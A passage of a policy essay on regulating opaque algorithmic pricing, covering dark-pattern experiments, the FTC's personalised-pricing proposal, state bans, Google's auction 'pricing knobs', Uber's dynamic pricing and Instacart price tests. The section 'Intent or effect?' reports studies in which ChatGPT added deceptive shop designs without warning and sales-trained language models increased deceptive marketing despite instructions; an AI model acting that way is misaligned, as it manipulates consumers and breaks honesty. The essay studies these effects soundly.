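A 2009 US credit card law both limited some fees and required a new disclosure, which allows a rare comparison of the two approaches. In *Regulating Consumer Financial Products*, Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues (2015) compared consumer cards with small-business cards, which the law didn't cover. They estimated that the fee limits saved consumers $11.9 billion a year, and found no sign that banks responded by charging more interest or lending less. The law also made banks print on each bill how much a customer would save by paying off the balance in three years. Slightly more customers then made the payment needed to do this, but total repayments didn't detectably change.

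That is good evidence for limiting charges that lawmakers can name, such as late fees, but weaker evidence about learned rules, whose harmful features may have no name.

### Designs that steer people

Most of the evidence that companies can profit from customers' mistakes concerns dark patterns, a term the designer Harry Brignull introduced in 2010. A dark pattern is a design that steers people into choices they would not make if they understood them or were not pressured. Common examples are a countdown timer for an offer that doesn't expire, a subscription that takes one click to start and a phone call to cancel, and a fee that first appears on the last page of checkout. *Dark Patterns at Scale* (Mathur, Acar and colleagues, 2019) reports an automated search of about 11,000 shopping websites that found such designs on 11% of them. The software looked mainly at text, so it would have missed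 many others.

Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, measured how well these designs work. They asked almost 2,000 American adults about privacy, then offered them an identity-theft protection plan that was free for six months and cost a monthly fee after that. The offer was fictitious, but the participants didn't know this. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three versions:

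- The control version had two plain buttons, to accept or decline.
- The mild version replaced these with "Accept and continue (recommended)" and "Other options". People who chose the second had to pick between two loaded statements, one of which said that they didn't want to protect their data, and then give a reason for declining.
- The aggressive version added up to three screens about identity theft, each with a ten-second countdown, followed by a confusingly worded question about whether they were sure.

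In the control group, 11.3% accepted the plan. The mild version raised this to 25.8% and the aggressive one to 41.9%. Roughly tripling the monthly fee made no detectable difference. Some people may have planned to cancel before the free period ended, so not every acceptance was necessarily a mistake, but this applies equally to the control group, so it can't explain the gap.

Only the aggressive version made people angry, so a company that cares about its reputation has a reason to prefer mild patterns. The mild patterns also worked especially well on people with less education. A second experiment tested individual techniques. Putting the price in less prominent text about doubled acceptance, while claims that the offer was scarce did little.

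In 2015 the ticket resale site StubHub ran a field experiment on several million users. It showed half of them the full price of each ticket from the start and the other half the fees only at checkout. *Price Salience and Product Choice* (Blake, Moshary and colleagues, 2021) reports that people who saw the fees late spent about 21% more and were 14% more likely to buy. They also chose more expensive seats. StubHub then began showing all users the fees only at checkout.

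StubHub showed every buyer in the experiment the full price before they paid, but only after they had picked their seats and begun to think of them as theirs. The obvious remedy is earlier disclosure, which the United States has adopted. An FTC rule that took effect in May 2025 bars misleading fees for live events and short-term lodging, and requires sellers to include mandatory charges in the advertised price. In April 2026 StubHub agreed to refund $10 million in fees over what the FTC called deceptive ticket pricing. The rule works because it puts a single number where people compare tickets. It also bans the design that left mandatory charges out of the advertised price, so the choice between disclosure and prohibition is sometimes less stark than either side suggests.

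### A trained adversary

Someone had to invent the countdown timer and the late fee. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, had a computer discover how to steer people for itself. Their method has three steps:

1. Record people playing a simple game, and train a neural network to predict each person's next choice from their previous choices and rewards.
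2. Train a second network, the adversary, against this simulated player. It controls part of the game and learns by trial and error to produce whatever behaviour the researchers specify.
3. Let the adversary play against new people.

In the first game, people chose between two buttons 100 times and sometimes won a reward. Before each choice, the adversary decided whether each button would give a reward. Its goal was to make people favour one button, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each, so neither was better overall. People saw the result only for the button they pressed.

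The adversary learned to place rewards for its preferred button where people were likely to find them. It used up the other button's rewards when people were unlikely to press it. People chose the preferred button about 70% of the time, compared with the 50% one would expect from two buttons with equal rewards.

In the second game, people had to press a key for one shape and hold back for another. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes, yet it increased mistakes by nearly a quarter. In the third, people repeatedly handed money to the adversary, which tripled it and decided how much to return. The adversary learned to keep as much as possible when trained to do so, but it also learned to split the earnings evenly when trained for that, so the method is not harmful in itself.

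These games were short, the stakes were small, and the players had little reason to suspect anyone. Shoppers spending their own money might be harder to steer. But the adversary worked under tight constraints, while a large retailer has far more data and can try far more than two buttons.

The button game shows that an accurate disclosure might not help much. "Each button will pay 25 times in 100 rounds" is true and would probably have reassured people. "A program is timing the rewards to draw you to the left button" would have been much more useful, because someone who knew this could try the other button. But a company could write the second notice only if it knew what its system had learned to do.

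### When the harm is in the rule

The analogy between dark patterns and learned mechanisms is imperfect. A dark pattern is usually part of the interface, and a company can remove it without changing the product or its price. A learned mechanism can have a clear, honest interface and do all its harm through the outcomes it produces. Whether the research on dark patterns supports banning such a rule depends on how the rule takes people's money, and the answer differs across three cases.

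In the weekly auction, the reserve is learned from the last high bid, so a bidder who is honest early on pays more later. The bidding page contains no false statement or trick button, but the auction still fits the definition of a dark pattern because the bidder makes a choice they would not make if they understood the rule. The button game fits for the same reason.

The one-off reserve of 9.90 is a different case, because a bidder who understood it completely would still bid honestly and pay the price. The complaint is that the seller keeps almost all the value. Experiments on confusing buttons are irrelevant to that complaint, which is about fair shares.

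The emergency fare doesn't quite fit either. The passenger is under great pressure, but the company didn't create it. Courts have long dealt with similar bargains without needing a theory of manipulation. In the English case of *The Port Caledonia and the Anna* (1903), two ships were in danger of colliding in a storm, and the master of a tug demanded £1,000 or "no rope". The captain understood the terms and agreed. The court set the agreement aside and awarded the tug £200.

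So the experiments support a ban on rules that profit from people's misunderstanding. A ban on the 9.90 reserve or the emergency fare needs a further argument about how much a seller may take from someone who has no good alternative. Advocates of bans often don't separate the two arguments. In an interview for *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (Smalley, 2026), George Slover of the Center for Democracy and Technology called it "viscerally offensive" to consumers that companies size up their willingness to pay, and said that shoppers used to be essentially anonymous when a seller set the price. That anonymity protected even shoppers who fully understood the pricing, because the seller didn't know how much they would pay.

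### Intent or effect?

A system trained to raise revenue may find a deceptive strategy that nobody had thought of, though people who talk about tricks and manipulation usually imagine someone who meant to deceive.

In *Create a Fear of Missing Out*, Krauß, McGill and colleagues (2025) report an everyday version of this. They asked 20 people to build parts of a fictitious web shop with ChatGPT, then to improve them with neutral requests, such as asking it to make a sale more likely. All 20 pages ended up with at least one deceptive design, and the average was five. The model gave no warnings, and only four participants expressed concern about the results. The study used GPT-4, now an old model, so the frequency may have changed.

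*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) found the same effect when language models were trained to write sales pitches that won over simulated customers. Sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14%, even though the models had instructions to stick to the facts. The customers were also language models, so the exact figures may not apply to people.

A law that required proof of intent would miss cases like these, and it could encourage companies to know less. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, paid people according to the die rolls they reported. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, but only 12% to 16% were honest when all they could do was give a machine a general goal somewhere between accuracy and profit. The vague goal let them profit from a lie without having to ask for one, and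 "maximise revenue" is a similarly vague instruction.

Several legal tests already take effects into account. California's privacy law defines a dark pattern as a user interface that has the substantial effect of impairing autonomy or choice. The EU's AI Act prohibits AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting behaviour, if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. California's definition probably would not cover a learned reserve price, because it applies to user interfaces. The EU's wording is broader, but it would be hard to show that an ordinary overcharge was a significant harm.

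An effect test is difficult to apply because every price and every web page affects what people choose. A regulator needs a baseline to judge what they would have chosen otherwise. StubHub had one because it showed half its users the full price from the start. Many online companies routinely run such experiments, so a court could often demand the comparison. A baseline is much harder to find for a system that gives every customer a different offer and changes weekly.

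An effect test can also punish a company for a result it could not have foreseen. The most workable answer is probably to use effects to decide whether a company must stop using a rule, and to reserve the heaviest penalties for companies that knew about the harm or chose not to look for it.

### The FTC's proposal

The FTC published its proposed statement on 19 August 2026. In it, the agency says that Congress has not given it the power to prohibit personalised pricing outright. The agency relies instead on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits deceptive and unfair practices, and it explains the test for each.

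A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably about something material, meaning something likely to affect what the consumer does. One of the FTC's examples is a grocery chain that charges a delivery customer more for milk because data show several children in the household. The customer sees an ordinary price and reasonably assumes that the neighbours would see the same one. The omission is material because a customer who knew the price was higher could have shopped elsewhere. The test does not require that the chain meant to deceive anyone.

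A practice is unfair if it meets three conditions:

- It causes substantial injury to consumers, or is likely to.
- They cannot reasonably avoid the injury.
- Benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

The extra cost of the milk may count as an injury, since a small loss to many people can be substantial. The parents can't avoid a surcharge they don't know about. The FTC argues that any benefits of personalised pricing would still exist if the chain were open about it.

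Where customers expect everyone to pay the same, a company should therefore clearly disclose that the price is personalised, on what basis, and from what types of data. Calling a price "specially selected" would not be enough. But the FTC thinks a company could probably satisfy this by telling customers that the price reflects an estimate of what they are willing to pay, based on their past purchases from the same shop through the same account, provided this is complete and true. People could then correct wrong data, browse privately or go to another shop.

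Since November 2025, New York State has required many businesses to give customers a shorter notice: "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." The notice doesn't include which data the company used or whether the customer is paying more or less than other people. The FTC's version is much more useful, but it also doesn't require the company to state the ordinary price, which is probably what shoppers would most like to see.

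Advocates of bans can accept the FTC's reasoning so far and still object that disclosure, though it ends the deception, may not make the injury any easier to avoid. This is especially true for the passenger on the way to hospital, who can't do anything with the information. By the FTC's own test, that fare could be unfair even if the company had fully disclosed it. The FTC says in a footnote that it takes no position for now on whether some fully disclosed practices are unfair.

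The duty to disclose also depends on what people expect. The FTC treats insurance and credit differently because people know that those prices depend on the individual. If most supermarkets personalised their prices and shoppers got used to it, it would be harder to argue that supermarkets mislead them by not disclosing it.

The statement was still a proposal on 5 October 2026, when the law firm Wiley described it in *Personalized Pricing Scrutiny Expands as FTC Previews Activity*. Even in its final form, it would not be binding, and the FTC would still have to prove in each case that a company had broken an existing law.

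### Bans in Maryland and New York

Maryland was the first state to ban personalised pricing of groceries. According to the law firm Hunton, the governor signed the Protection From Predatory Pricing Act on 28 April 2026, and it took effect on 1 October. The details are in the Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2026). Large food shops and grocery delivery services may not use a customer's personal data to set a personalised price, or to charge more for most groceries. (The Act calls this "dynamic pricing", a term that usually refers to prices that change with demand.) Fines can reach $10,000 for a first violation and $25,000 for a repeat violation. But the attorney general must first give the company 45 days to fix the problem, and can't take action if it does. Customers can't sue under the Act.

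New York City's bill is much broader. intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 891* (2026) summarises it as a ban on charging customers different prices for the same thing when an algorithm sets those prices "completely or in part" by using personal data. The council passed it 44 to 5 on 12 November 2026. The bill sets fines of up to $1,000 per violation.

The main bans compare as follows:

| Law | Sellers covered | What it still allows | Status |
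| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maryland | Food shops of at least 15,000 square feet, and grocery delivery services | Promotions, loyalty and subscription prices, prices offered in return for data with consent, differences in cost or location | In force since 1 October 2026 |
| Seattle | Grocery chains with at least 20 shops worldwide | Conventional loyalty programmes and broadly available group discounts | Signed in October 2026, due to take effect on 1 September 2027 |
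| New York City | Most businesses, online and in shops | "Bona fide" discounts and some regulated activities | Passed on 12 November 2026, awaiting the mayor's signature in early December |
| New York State | Businesses online and in shops | Some exceptions, whose meaning is in dispute | Passed in June 2026, the governor still undecided on 19 November |

The city bill seems likely to become law. Mayor Zohran Mamdani welcomed its passage, and under the city's charter a bill he neither signs nor vetoes becomes law after 30 days.

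The state's bill is less certain. Vimal (2026), in *New York moves to outlaw algorithm-based personalised pricing*, explains that the One Fair Price Act would amend the same section of state law that now requires the notice, so it would replace disclosure with a ban. Clark (2026), in *Tish James vs. The Business Council on surveillance pricing*, reports that as of 19 November Governor Kathy Hochul had not decided whether to sign it. Smalley adds that advocates fear Hochul will sign it only after weakening its wording.

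These laws apply only to what customers pay, not to learned mechanisms in general. They don't cover drivers' pay, and an advertiser bidding against a learned reserve would probably get no help from them. They also don't stop a company from using machine learning to find a higher price for everyone. ZipRecruiter gained most of its extra revenue that way, and a ban on personalised prices would not have prevented that increase.

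Lawmakers have also acted without knowing how common the practice is. The FTC says that its extent "is not well understood", and Smalley describes the public evidence as limited, though there are some documented cases. *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data* (Kim, 2026) describes an investigation in which the price of a television in Target's app changed by $100 depending on whether the shopper was inside the shop or in its car park. The council also cited a whistleblower who alleged that a ride-hailing company charged people more when their phone batteries were low. But many of the companies under scrutiny deny personalising prices, and a ban does little to establish the facts. Disclosure has the advantage of producing evidence, as does compulsory investigation. In October, for example, the FTC ordered nine companies, including Uber, Walmart and Target,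 to answer questions about how they use personal data to set prices and pay.

### Discounts and where to draw the line

Business groups reply that bans will cost customers money. The Business Council of New York State argues that the state bill would stop companies from offering certain discounts based on personal data, and Clark reports that the council has begun a six-figure campaign against the bill. The office of Attorney General Letitia James, which helped write the bill, disputes this reading. The Partnership for New York City objected that the phrase "in whole or in part" in the city's bill, as introduced, is so broad that any use of customer data in a pricing decision could break the law. Small businesses might drop even permitted discounts to avoid the legal risk.

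The objection has some support from Dubé and Misra, who estimate that most ZipRecruiter customers would pay more if the company replaced personalised prices with the most profitable uniform price.

A partial ban can also affect competition in ways that hurt consumers. The FTC cites a 2024 study by Andrew Rhodes and Jidong Zhou, which found that consumers can be worse off when only some companies in a market can personalise prices than when all or none can. Maryland's law exempts small shops, and Seattle's exempts small chains. These exemptions may not matter much in practice, because the large chains have most of the data, but they are a reason not to assume that a partial ban brings a proportionate share of a full ban's benefit.

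Supporters of bans reply that discounts don't have to depend on secret profiles. The New York City bill allows buy-one-get-one-free offers, loyalty programmes and reductions for students and veterans. According to the NYC Food Policy Center's *New York Takes On Surveillance and Dynamic Pricing*, the version introduced in May also allowed publicly advertised discounts and price differences that reflect the actual cost of supply. A shop can still help people on low incomes by offering a discount that anyone who qualifies can claim, but it can't limit the discount to people who would otherwise not have bought.

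Exceptions like these can let a shop continue a banned practice in another form. Suppose a shop wants to charge one customer $4 for a box of cereal and another $5. It could set the price at $4 and add $1 for the second customer, which Maryland appears to prohibit. Or it could set the price at $5 and send the first customer a $1 coupon through its loyalty app. The customers would still pay $4 and $5, but the exemption for loyalty programmes may cover the discount. Consumer Reports, a consumer advocacy group, says that the final Maryland law falls short, and notes that the state's retail lobby dropped its opposition once lawmakers had added several exemptions.

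Maryland also exempts a price offered to someone who agrees to provide personal data in return. A ban with this exception can work much like a disclosure law, because the customer again has to judge whether the price is worth the data, usually without knowing what the shop will infer from it.

A narrower exception would allow a personal discount only if the shop published the conditions and gave the same reduction to everyone who met them. The New York City Council says it intends to permit discounts that are "legitimate and transparent", which suggests it leans toward such an exception. Under this exception, the coupon for $1 off would be legal if every student could get it, but illegal if an algorithm had picked the recipients. Whether a pricing rule was banned would then depend on whether it was legible.

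Governments can also limit outcomes and leave companies free to choose their methods. Since 2019 New York City has required ride-hailing companies to pay drivers a minimum amount for each trip, based on its time and distance. Uber can use any algorithm it likes to set pay above that minimum, and a driver can check with a calculator that a payment meets it. Limits on data are easier to get around, because a forbidden fact often has a legal substitute. For example, a shop that can't use a customer's income to set prices can charge more in a richer neighbourhood. Maryland expressly permits prices to vary by location when costs or demand differ.

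But somebody has to choose the number. If the floor is too high, companies may offer fewer trips, and if it is too low, it protects nobody. Choosing is easier for a driver's hourly pay or a late fee, where regulators can look up costs and wages, than for a reserve price in an auction for something with no obvious market value.

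## Whether optimised auctions and prices impose costs people cannot see

The effort worth putting into explaining, auditing or banning opaque rules depends partly on how much harm the rules do, which is hard to measure. A hidden cost is a loss that participants cannot detect or trace to the mechanism that imposes it, so they are badly placed to complain.

Three cases have come to light because somebody got information that participants don't normally have. A court made Google produce internal documents about its search ads. Uber drivers in Britain used data protection law to get their own records. Several hundred volunteers compared prices on Instacart, a grocery delivery app. The people who investigated these companies already suspected something, so the cases can show that hidden costs exist and how they arise, but not how common they are.

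### Google's "pricing knobs"

Google auctions the text ads that appear with its search results, and an advertiser pays only when somebody clicks. In simplified form, Google scores each ad by multiplying its bid by the chance that it will get a click, ranks the ads by score, and charges the winner the lowest bid that would have kept its place. Suppose one advertiser bids $10 a click and has a 10% chance of getting one, while a second bids $4 and has a 5% chance. Their scores are 1.00 and 0.20. The first could have matched the second's score with a bid of $2, so it pays $2 a click.

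In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta, of the federal district court in Washington, ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in internet search and in search text ads. The opinion describes several "pricing knobs", which are settings that let Google raise what the winner pays:

- Squashing reduces the advantage of an ad with a high predicted click rate. This lifts the runner-up's relative score, and with it the winner's price.
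- Format pricing charges advertisers more for larger or more elaborate ads, such as those with extra links.
- Under a randomised version of the auction, Google sometimes swaps the top two ads when their scores are close. An advertiser who wants to be sure of first place has to bid well clear of the runner-up.

A textbook version of squashing shows how finely a seller can adjust such a knob. Before multiplying, the seller raises each click rate to a power $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The winner's price in the example is then

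$$4 \times \left(\frac{0.05}{0.10}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha$ at 1, the price is $2, and at 0.9 it is $2.14, or 7% more. Each further cut of 0.1 raises the price another 7%, until it reaches $4 when $\alpha$ is 0. The same advertiser wins every time, and nobody has changed a bid. Google's real formula has more parts, but the principle is the same. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, said in testimony that the U.S. Department of Justice later quoted to the court, "If he changes the algorithm, you get a different answer." Jerry Dischler, who ran Google's ads business, testified in 2023 that the company's changes had raised prices by about 5% for the typical advertiser, and possibly by 10% for some queries.

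Advertisers mostly didn't notice when Google raised search ad prices. These prices constantly go up and down as rivals change their bids and people search for different things. According to the 2024 findings, which the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) repeated in its remedies opinion, Google raised prices in small steps so that advertisers would mistake the increases for ordinary "noise".

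A small price increase could be hard for an advertiser to detect. Suppose an advertiser's average price per click varies from week to week with a standard deviation of 10%, and Google raises it by 5%. For the increase to stand out by two standard errors, the advertiser would need about 32 weeks of data from before the change and 32 from after it, and nothing else could change during those 64 weeks. Google could measure the effect quickly, because it could test the new setting on a fraction of its millions of auctions and compare them with the rest during the same hours.

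Google also reduced what advertisers could see and control. In 2014 it ended their option to bid only on searches that exactly or almost exactly matched their keywords. This brought more bidders into each auction, which raised prices. In 2020 it cut back the reports that told advertisers which searches had triggered their ads, citing privacy.

AI played a fairly modest part. Machine learning predicts which ads people will click on, but the evidence at trial was about people at Google choosing the knobs and deciding how far to turn them, which is tuning in the terms used earlier. A system trained to raise revenue without losing advertisers might well find the same policy of small, frequent increases, because small increases lose the fewest advertisers, but the case doesn't show that any system has done so.

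The size of the loss is also uncertain. The government wanted an injunction, not damages, so the court did not need to calculate a total. Google argued at trial that its ads had improved. If so, a higher price per click is not necessarily a worse deal. That is a reasonable defence of the long-run rise in prices, but a weaker one of squashing, which in the example doubles the price of the same ad.

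### The order to disclose auction changes

The September 2025 remedies opinion in *United States v. Google LLC* requires Google to disclose material changes to its ad auctions. One aim is to stop Google from raising prices by "secretly fine-tuning its ad auctions" (Mehta, 2025).

Section VI.A of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (5 December 2025) requires Google to report periodically to the government and to a technical committee of independent experts. For each change that meets certain criteria, Google must either show what it has told the public or explain why it doesn't need to disclose the change publicly. The government can challenge a disclosure it finds inadequate. Google doesn't have to report experiments, but it must report any lasting change that results from one. Public notices must not reveal trade secrets.

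The judgment leaves the government to propose the criteria, with the committee's advice. The government had originally wanted a monthly report of every change. A Google executive testified that this could mean thousands of disclosures a year, and that it would be hard to define a "change". Mehta agreed that the burden was a problem, and suggested focusing on full launches, or on changes that Google expects to raise the typical advertiser's price by more than some percentage.

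A threshold of that kind could miss the practice that led to the order. If Google had to report any change that raised prices by 3% or more, it could make ten changes of 2% each, raising prices by 22% in total, and report none of them. The committee could fix this by applying the threshold to the total increase over a year. It would also need to check more than the typical advertiser's price, since a change can leave that price unchanged and raise some advertisers' prices a great deal. If a learning system adjusts the auction continuously, there may be no separate changes to report, and a running total would then be the only sensible measure.

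Mehta also refused to order two other things advertisers might have wanted, a return to exact keyword matching and detailed data on every ad shown. He accepted that the data would benefit advertisers but saw little evidence that it would increase competition. Advertisers tend to divide their budgets between search engines roughly by market share, and nothing at the remedies hearing suggested that better reports would change this.

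Putting section VI.A into practice has been slow. The court appointed three members of the committee in January 2026, but they did not properly start work until the end of March. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' First Status Report on Google's Compliance with the Final Judgment* (2026) shows that by 4 May the government had briefed them on the auction remedy, but the committee still had two places to fill. The agreement on access to Google's source code and algorithms was still a draft.

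There have been disputes since. Mehta said in June that Google deserved more information about the committee, as May (2026) reported in *US judge in Google search antitrust case wary of technical committee*. Google later told the court that the enforcers were demanding measures beyond the remedies order, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*. The committee could still succeed despite this slow start. *Designing the Technical Committee* (2026), from KGI, a research institute at Georgetown University, credits a similar body with an important part in the Microsoft antitrust remedies two decades ago.

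Both sides have appealed. The enforcers mainly object that the remedies are too weak. MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports that they want to stop Google from sharing search ad revenue with Apple and others. Google is challenging the monopoly finding itself, arguing that "Competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws", as quoted in MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). If Google wins, section VI.A will presumably be overturned too. The two sides jointly asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

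### The ad exchange, and why it is hard to sue

A separate case concerns the display ads that Google places on other companies' websites. On 2 September 2026 Judge Leonie Brinkema, in Virginia, declined to make Google sell its ad exchange but ordered changes to the auction rules, PPC Land (2026) reports. Google must share live bids from its exchange with rival systems that publishers use to sell ads. It may not use "last look", which a rival exchange suing Google compares to opening the envelope with the winning bid and then bidding after everyone else. Publishers may again set different price floors for different bidders.

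This should help publishers and rival exchanges. It may not make things clearer for advertisers, who could now face a floor that a publisher has set for them alone, much like the secret reserve of 8 in the first example. Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal* reports that the government has called the fix substantial but left itself room to appeal.

Advertisers have also had trouble getting compensation. In December 2025 a federal judge refused to let a group of them sue as a class, partly because of Project Bernanke, a programme that began in 2013. Under it, Google varied the margin it took from one ad sale to the next while keeping the average roughly stable. A class generally has to show that it can prove harm with evidence common to all its members. When prices vary so widely, some advertisers may have lost heavily and others nothing, so each might need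 a separate analysis. Publishers have had more success. Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'* mentions a certified class of publishers that is trying to keep its trial on schedule.

The variation that makes a loss hard to notice can also make it hard to prove in court. One small advertiser is unlikely to pay for an economist to reconstruct its auctions, even if advertisers' combined losses are very large.

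### Uber's variable cut

Until 2023, Uber drivers in Britain could check their pay because fares depended on the time and distance of a trip, and Uber kept a fixed share, at first 20% and later 25%. Uber introduced "dynamic pricing" in London in February 2023 and in the rest of the country by the summer. Its systems now set the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip, based on where and when the trip takes place, how likely the driver and passenger are to cancel, and other factors that Uber hasn't disclosed.

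Uber's pricing goes further than adjusting a single setting, because no simple formula now connects what the passenger pays with what the driver gets. Outsiders don't know how much of the pricing rule a learning system works out for itself. In early 2024 Uber's chief executive told investors that the company was focusing on "the right trip at the right price to the right driver", based partly on patterns in drivers' behaviour.

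Uber shows drivers what they will earn from a trip before they accept it, but it doesn't show them the fare and forbids them to ask the passenger. Before the ban, one driver asked and found that the passenger had paid £64 for a trip that earned the driver £32.

Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, found a way round this. European and British law entitles people to a copy of the data that a company holds about them, and Uber's copies included the fares. Working with Worker Info Exchange, a nonprofit that represents gig workers, the Oxford researchers pooled the records of 258 drivers, covering 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. These are their figures for average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation and before fuel, insurance and other costs:

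| | Year before dynamic pricing | Year after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counting all the time a driver was available for work | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Counting only trips and driving to pickups | £37.01 | £35.91 |

The first row, which uses an employment tribunal's definition of working time, shows hourly pay falling by 14%. The second uses Uber's definition and shows it falling by 3%. Dividing the first row by the second suggests that drivers spent roughly 60% of their available time on a trip or on the way to one before the change, and 53% after it. So around four-fifths of the 14% fall came from more waiting, and about a fifth from lower pay for the work itself.

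Uber's cut also changed in a way the average doesn't show. The mean stayed at 25%, but the median rose to 29%. On some trips Uber took more than half the fare, and on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. It tended to take a larger share of more expensive trips.

When Uber takes a larger percentage of higher fares, its share of total fares can rise even though its average cut per trip stays the same. If it takes 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £40 fare, its average cut over the two trips is 25%, as before, but it keeps £17 of the £50, or 34%. Binns and colleagues estimate that the amount Uber keeps per hour of trip time, after paying the driver, rose by 38%, from £8.47 to £11.70. Some of this rise may be inflation, since they don't appear to have adjusted the two figures for it, and the earlier period includes the pandemic.

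Uber replies that its share has been stable for many years, and that very high cuts on single trips are "not the case when averaged out over the week". The mean of 25% supports this. When the study came out, Uber also said it did not recognise the figures. Since around the end of 2024, it has shown drivers a weekly average of its cut, but not the cut on each trip. It calculates this average after subtracting passengers' discounts and charges such as London's congestion fee, which makes its share look smaller than in the study.

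The study has weaknesses. Its 258 drivers are a small fraction of the roughly 100,000 in the country, and they volunteered through an organisation that campaigns on drivers' pay, so they may have had more problems than most, though they look broadly like other drivers in age and sex. Comparing one year with the next also can't separate the effects of dynamic pricing from those of other changes. For example, drivers told the researchers that many new people had joined the platform, which would increase waiting times under any pricing rule. Binns and colleagues acknowledge that they can attribute the variation in Uber's cut to dynamic pricing, but not the fall in pay.

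Of the 114 drivers with records for every month from a year before the change to a year after it, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more. The group's average hourly earnings fell from £18.52 to £17.07. The study calls this a larger drop than the one across all drivers, which makes sense only if the £18.52 and £17.07 figures are not adjusted for inflation. A change in who was driving can't explain the drop within this group, but a change in the number of drivers still could.

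The study's claim that pay became unpredictable is less convincing. The researchers trained models to predict the pay for a trip from more than 60 facts about it, such as distance and time of day. A model trained on 2022 data failed completely on 2023 trips, but models trained on 2016 and 2017 data predicted 2023 pay quite well, which would be odd if dynamic pricing had overturned the old patterns. Uber changed how it recorded some of its data in 2022, which may partly explain these results. A model trained on 2023 data explained 89% of the variation in 2024 pay. Someone with thousands of pooled records could therefore learn the new rule within a year or so, though a driver with only their own trips would find it much harder.

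### Five prices for a dozen eggs

In December 2025 Consumer Reports and Groundwork Collaborative, a progressive economic policy group, published the results of tests of Instacart's prices in four American cities with 437 volunteers. Groundwork's report is titled *Same Cart, Different Price*. The volunteers looked up the same groceries from the same shop at the same time. About three-quarters of the items had more than one price, and some had five. At a Safeway in Washington, D.C., a dozen eggs cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79, depending on who was looking. The highest price for an item was on average 13% above the lowest, and the total for a basket typically varied by about 7%.

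The software behind these tests came from Eversight, a company Instacart bought in 2022 that used AI to help shops experiment with prices. Shoppers could see their own price and decide whether to pay it, but they had no sign that they were in an experiment or that someone else was paying 80 cents less for the same eggs.

Instacart said that the tests were short and random, didn't use personal data, and involved only ten retailers. It compared them with the price tests that shops have long run in their physical branches. The comparison is partly fair, but a shopper who pays more in one branch still sees the same price tag as everyone else in the aisle.

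The study measured how far prices varied, not how much the tests cost shoppers overall. If equal numbers of people saw each of the five egg prices, the average was $4.47, with the highest price 32 cents above that and the lowest 48 cents below. The study's best-known figure, that the differences could cost a family about $1,200 a year, compares a family that always gets the high prices with one that always gets the low ones. Nobody outside the companies knows what the average price would have been without the tests.

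The larger cost might have come later. A shop runs such tests to find out how much it can charge before people stop buying. If nearly everyone still buys eggs at $4.79, the shop has a good reason to charge everybody $4.79. All shoppers would then see the same price, and none could connect it to an experiment from the month before. ZipRecruiter's first pricing experiment similarly led to a higher price for all new customers.

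Within two weeks of the report, after heavy press coverage and news of an FTC inquiry, Instacart said it would no longer let retailers use the software to test item prices on its platform. The laws discussed earlier might not have stopped these tests. Maryland's ban and New York's notice requirement both apply only to prices set using personal data, and a computer can pick prices at random without it.

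### Opacity or market power?

A monopolist can overcharge people who understand the price. It therefore makes sense to check whether participants would have suffered a loss anyway, because they had no better alternative, before blaming it on an opaque rule.

The two causes are connected, because hiding prices can create market power, as the economist Peter Diamond showed in 1971. Suppose many shops sell the same thing for $5, but shoppers can't see a shop's price until they get there, and visiting another shop costs them 10 cents in time and trouble. Any shop can charge $5.09, since it isn't worth leaving to save 9 cents. Once all the shops have done this, each can add another 9 cents, and so on until they all charge what a monopolist would. This happens even though no shop is large and none has conspired with another. If shoppers could see every price for free, the shops would have to compete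 again.

Google is the clearest case of market power. Mehta found that its exclusive deals with phone makers and browser companies let it raise ad prices without any real competitive constraint. An advertiser who knew about every change to the auction would still have had to reach people who search on Google. In the squashing example, the winner's best bid is $10 whether or not it knows about the squashing, so knowing wouldn't have saved it any money. Knowing would have been more useful in the randomised auction, where the best bid depends on how often Google swaps the top two ads.

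But Google took care to hide the increases, which is strange if advertisers had no choice. The most likely explanation is that visible increases would have hurt its business. Some advertisers might have cut their budgets or moved a little spending elsewhere, and others might have complained to regulators years earlier. Secrecy probably let Google use its market power faster and with less trouble. Disclosure would have slowed the increases and perhaps brought the lawsuit forward, but without a serious rival to Google, it would not have returned prices to a competitive level.

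Drivers could see the largest part of the measured loss at Uber, which was time spent waiting for work, and they complained about it to the researchers. They couldn't see Uber's cut, but the change in pay for time on the job was small by comparison. Showing drivers the fare for each trip, as a Colorado law now requires, would tell them which trips were a bad deal, but it wouldn't shorten the wait. If a driver turned down a poor offer, it might simply go to someone else, because Uber pays nothing to keep extra drivers available.

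Under the old fixed commission, drivers knew Uber's cut and also automatically received 75% of any increase in what a passenger paid. Publishing Uber's cut on every trip would not by itself restore that link between fares and pay. Disclosure might still help drivers bargain as a group, since their representatives can already use the Oxford figures in their campaigns. But any benefit would come mainly from organised pressure, and very little from drivers choosing trips more wisely.

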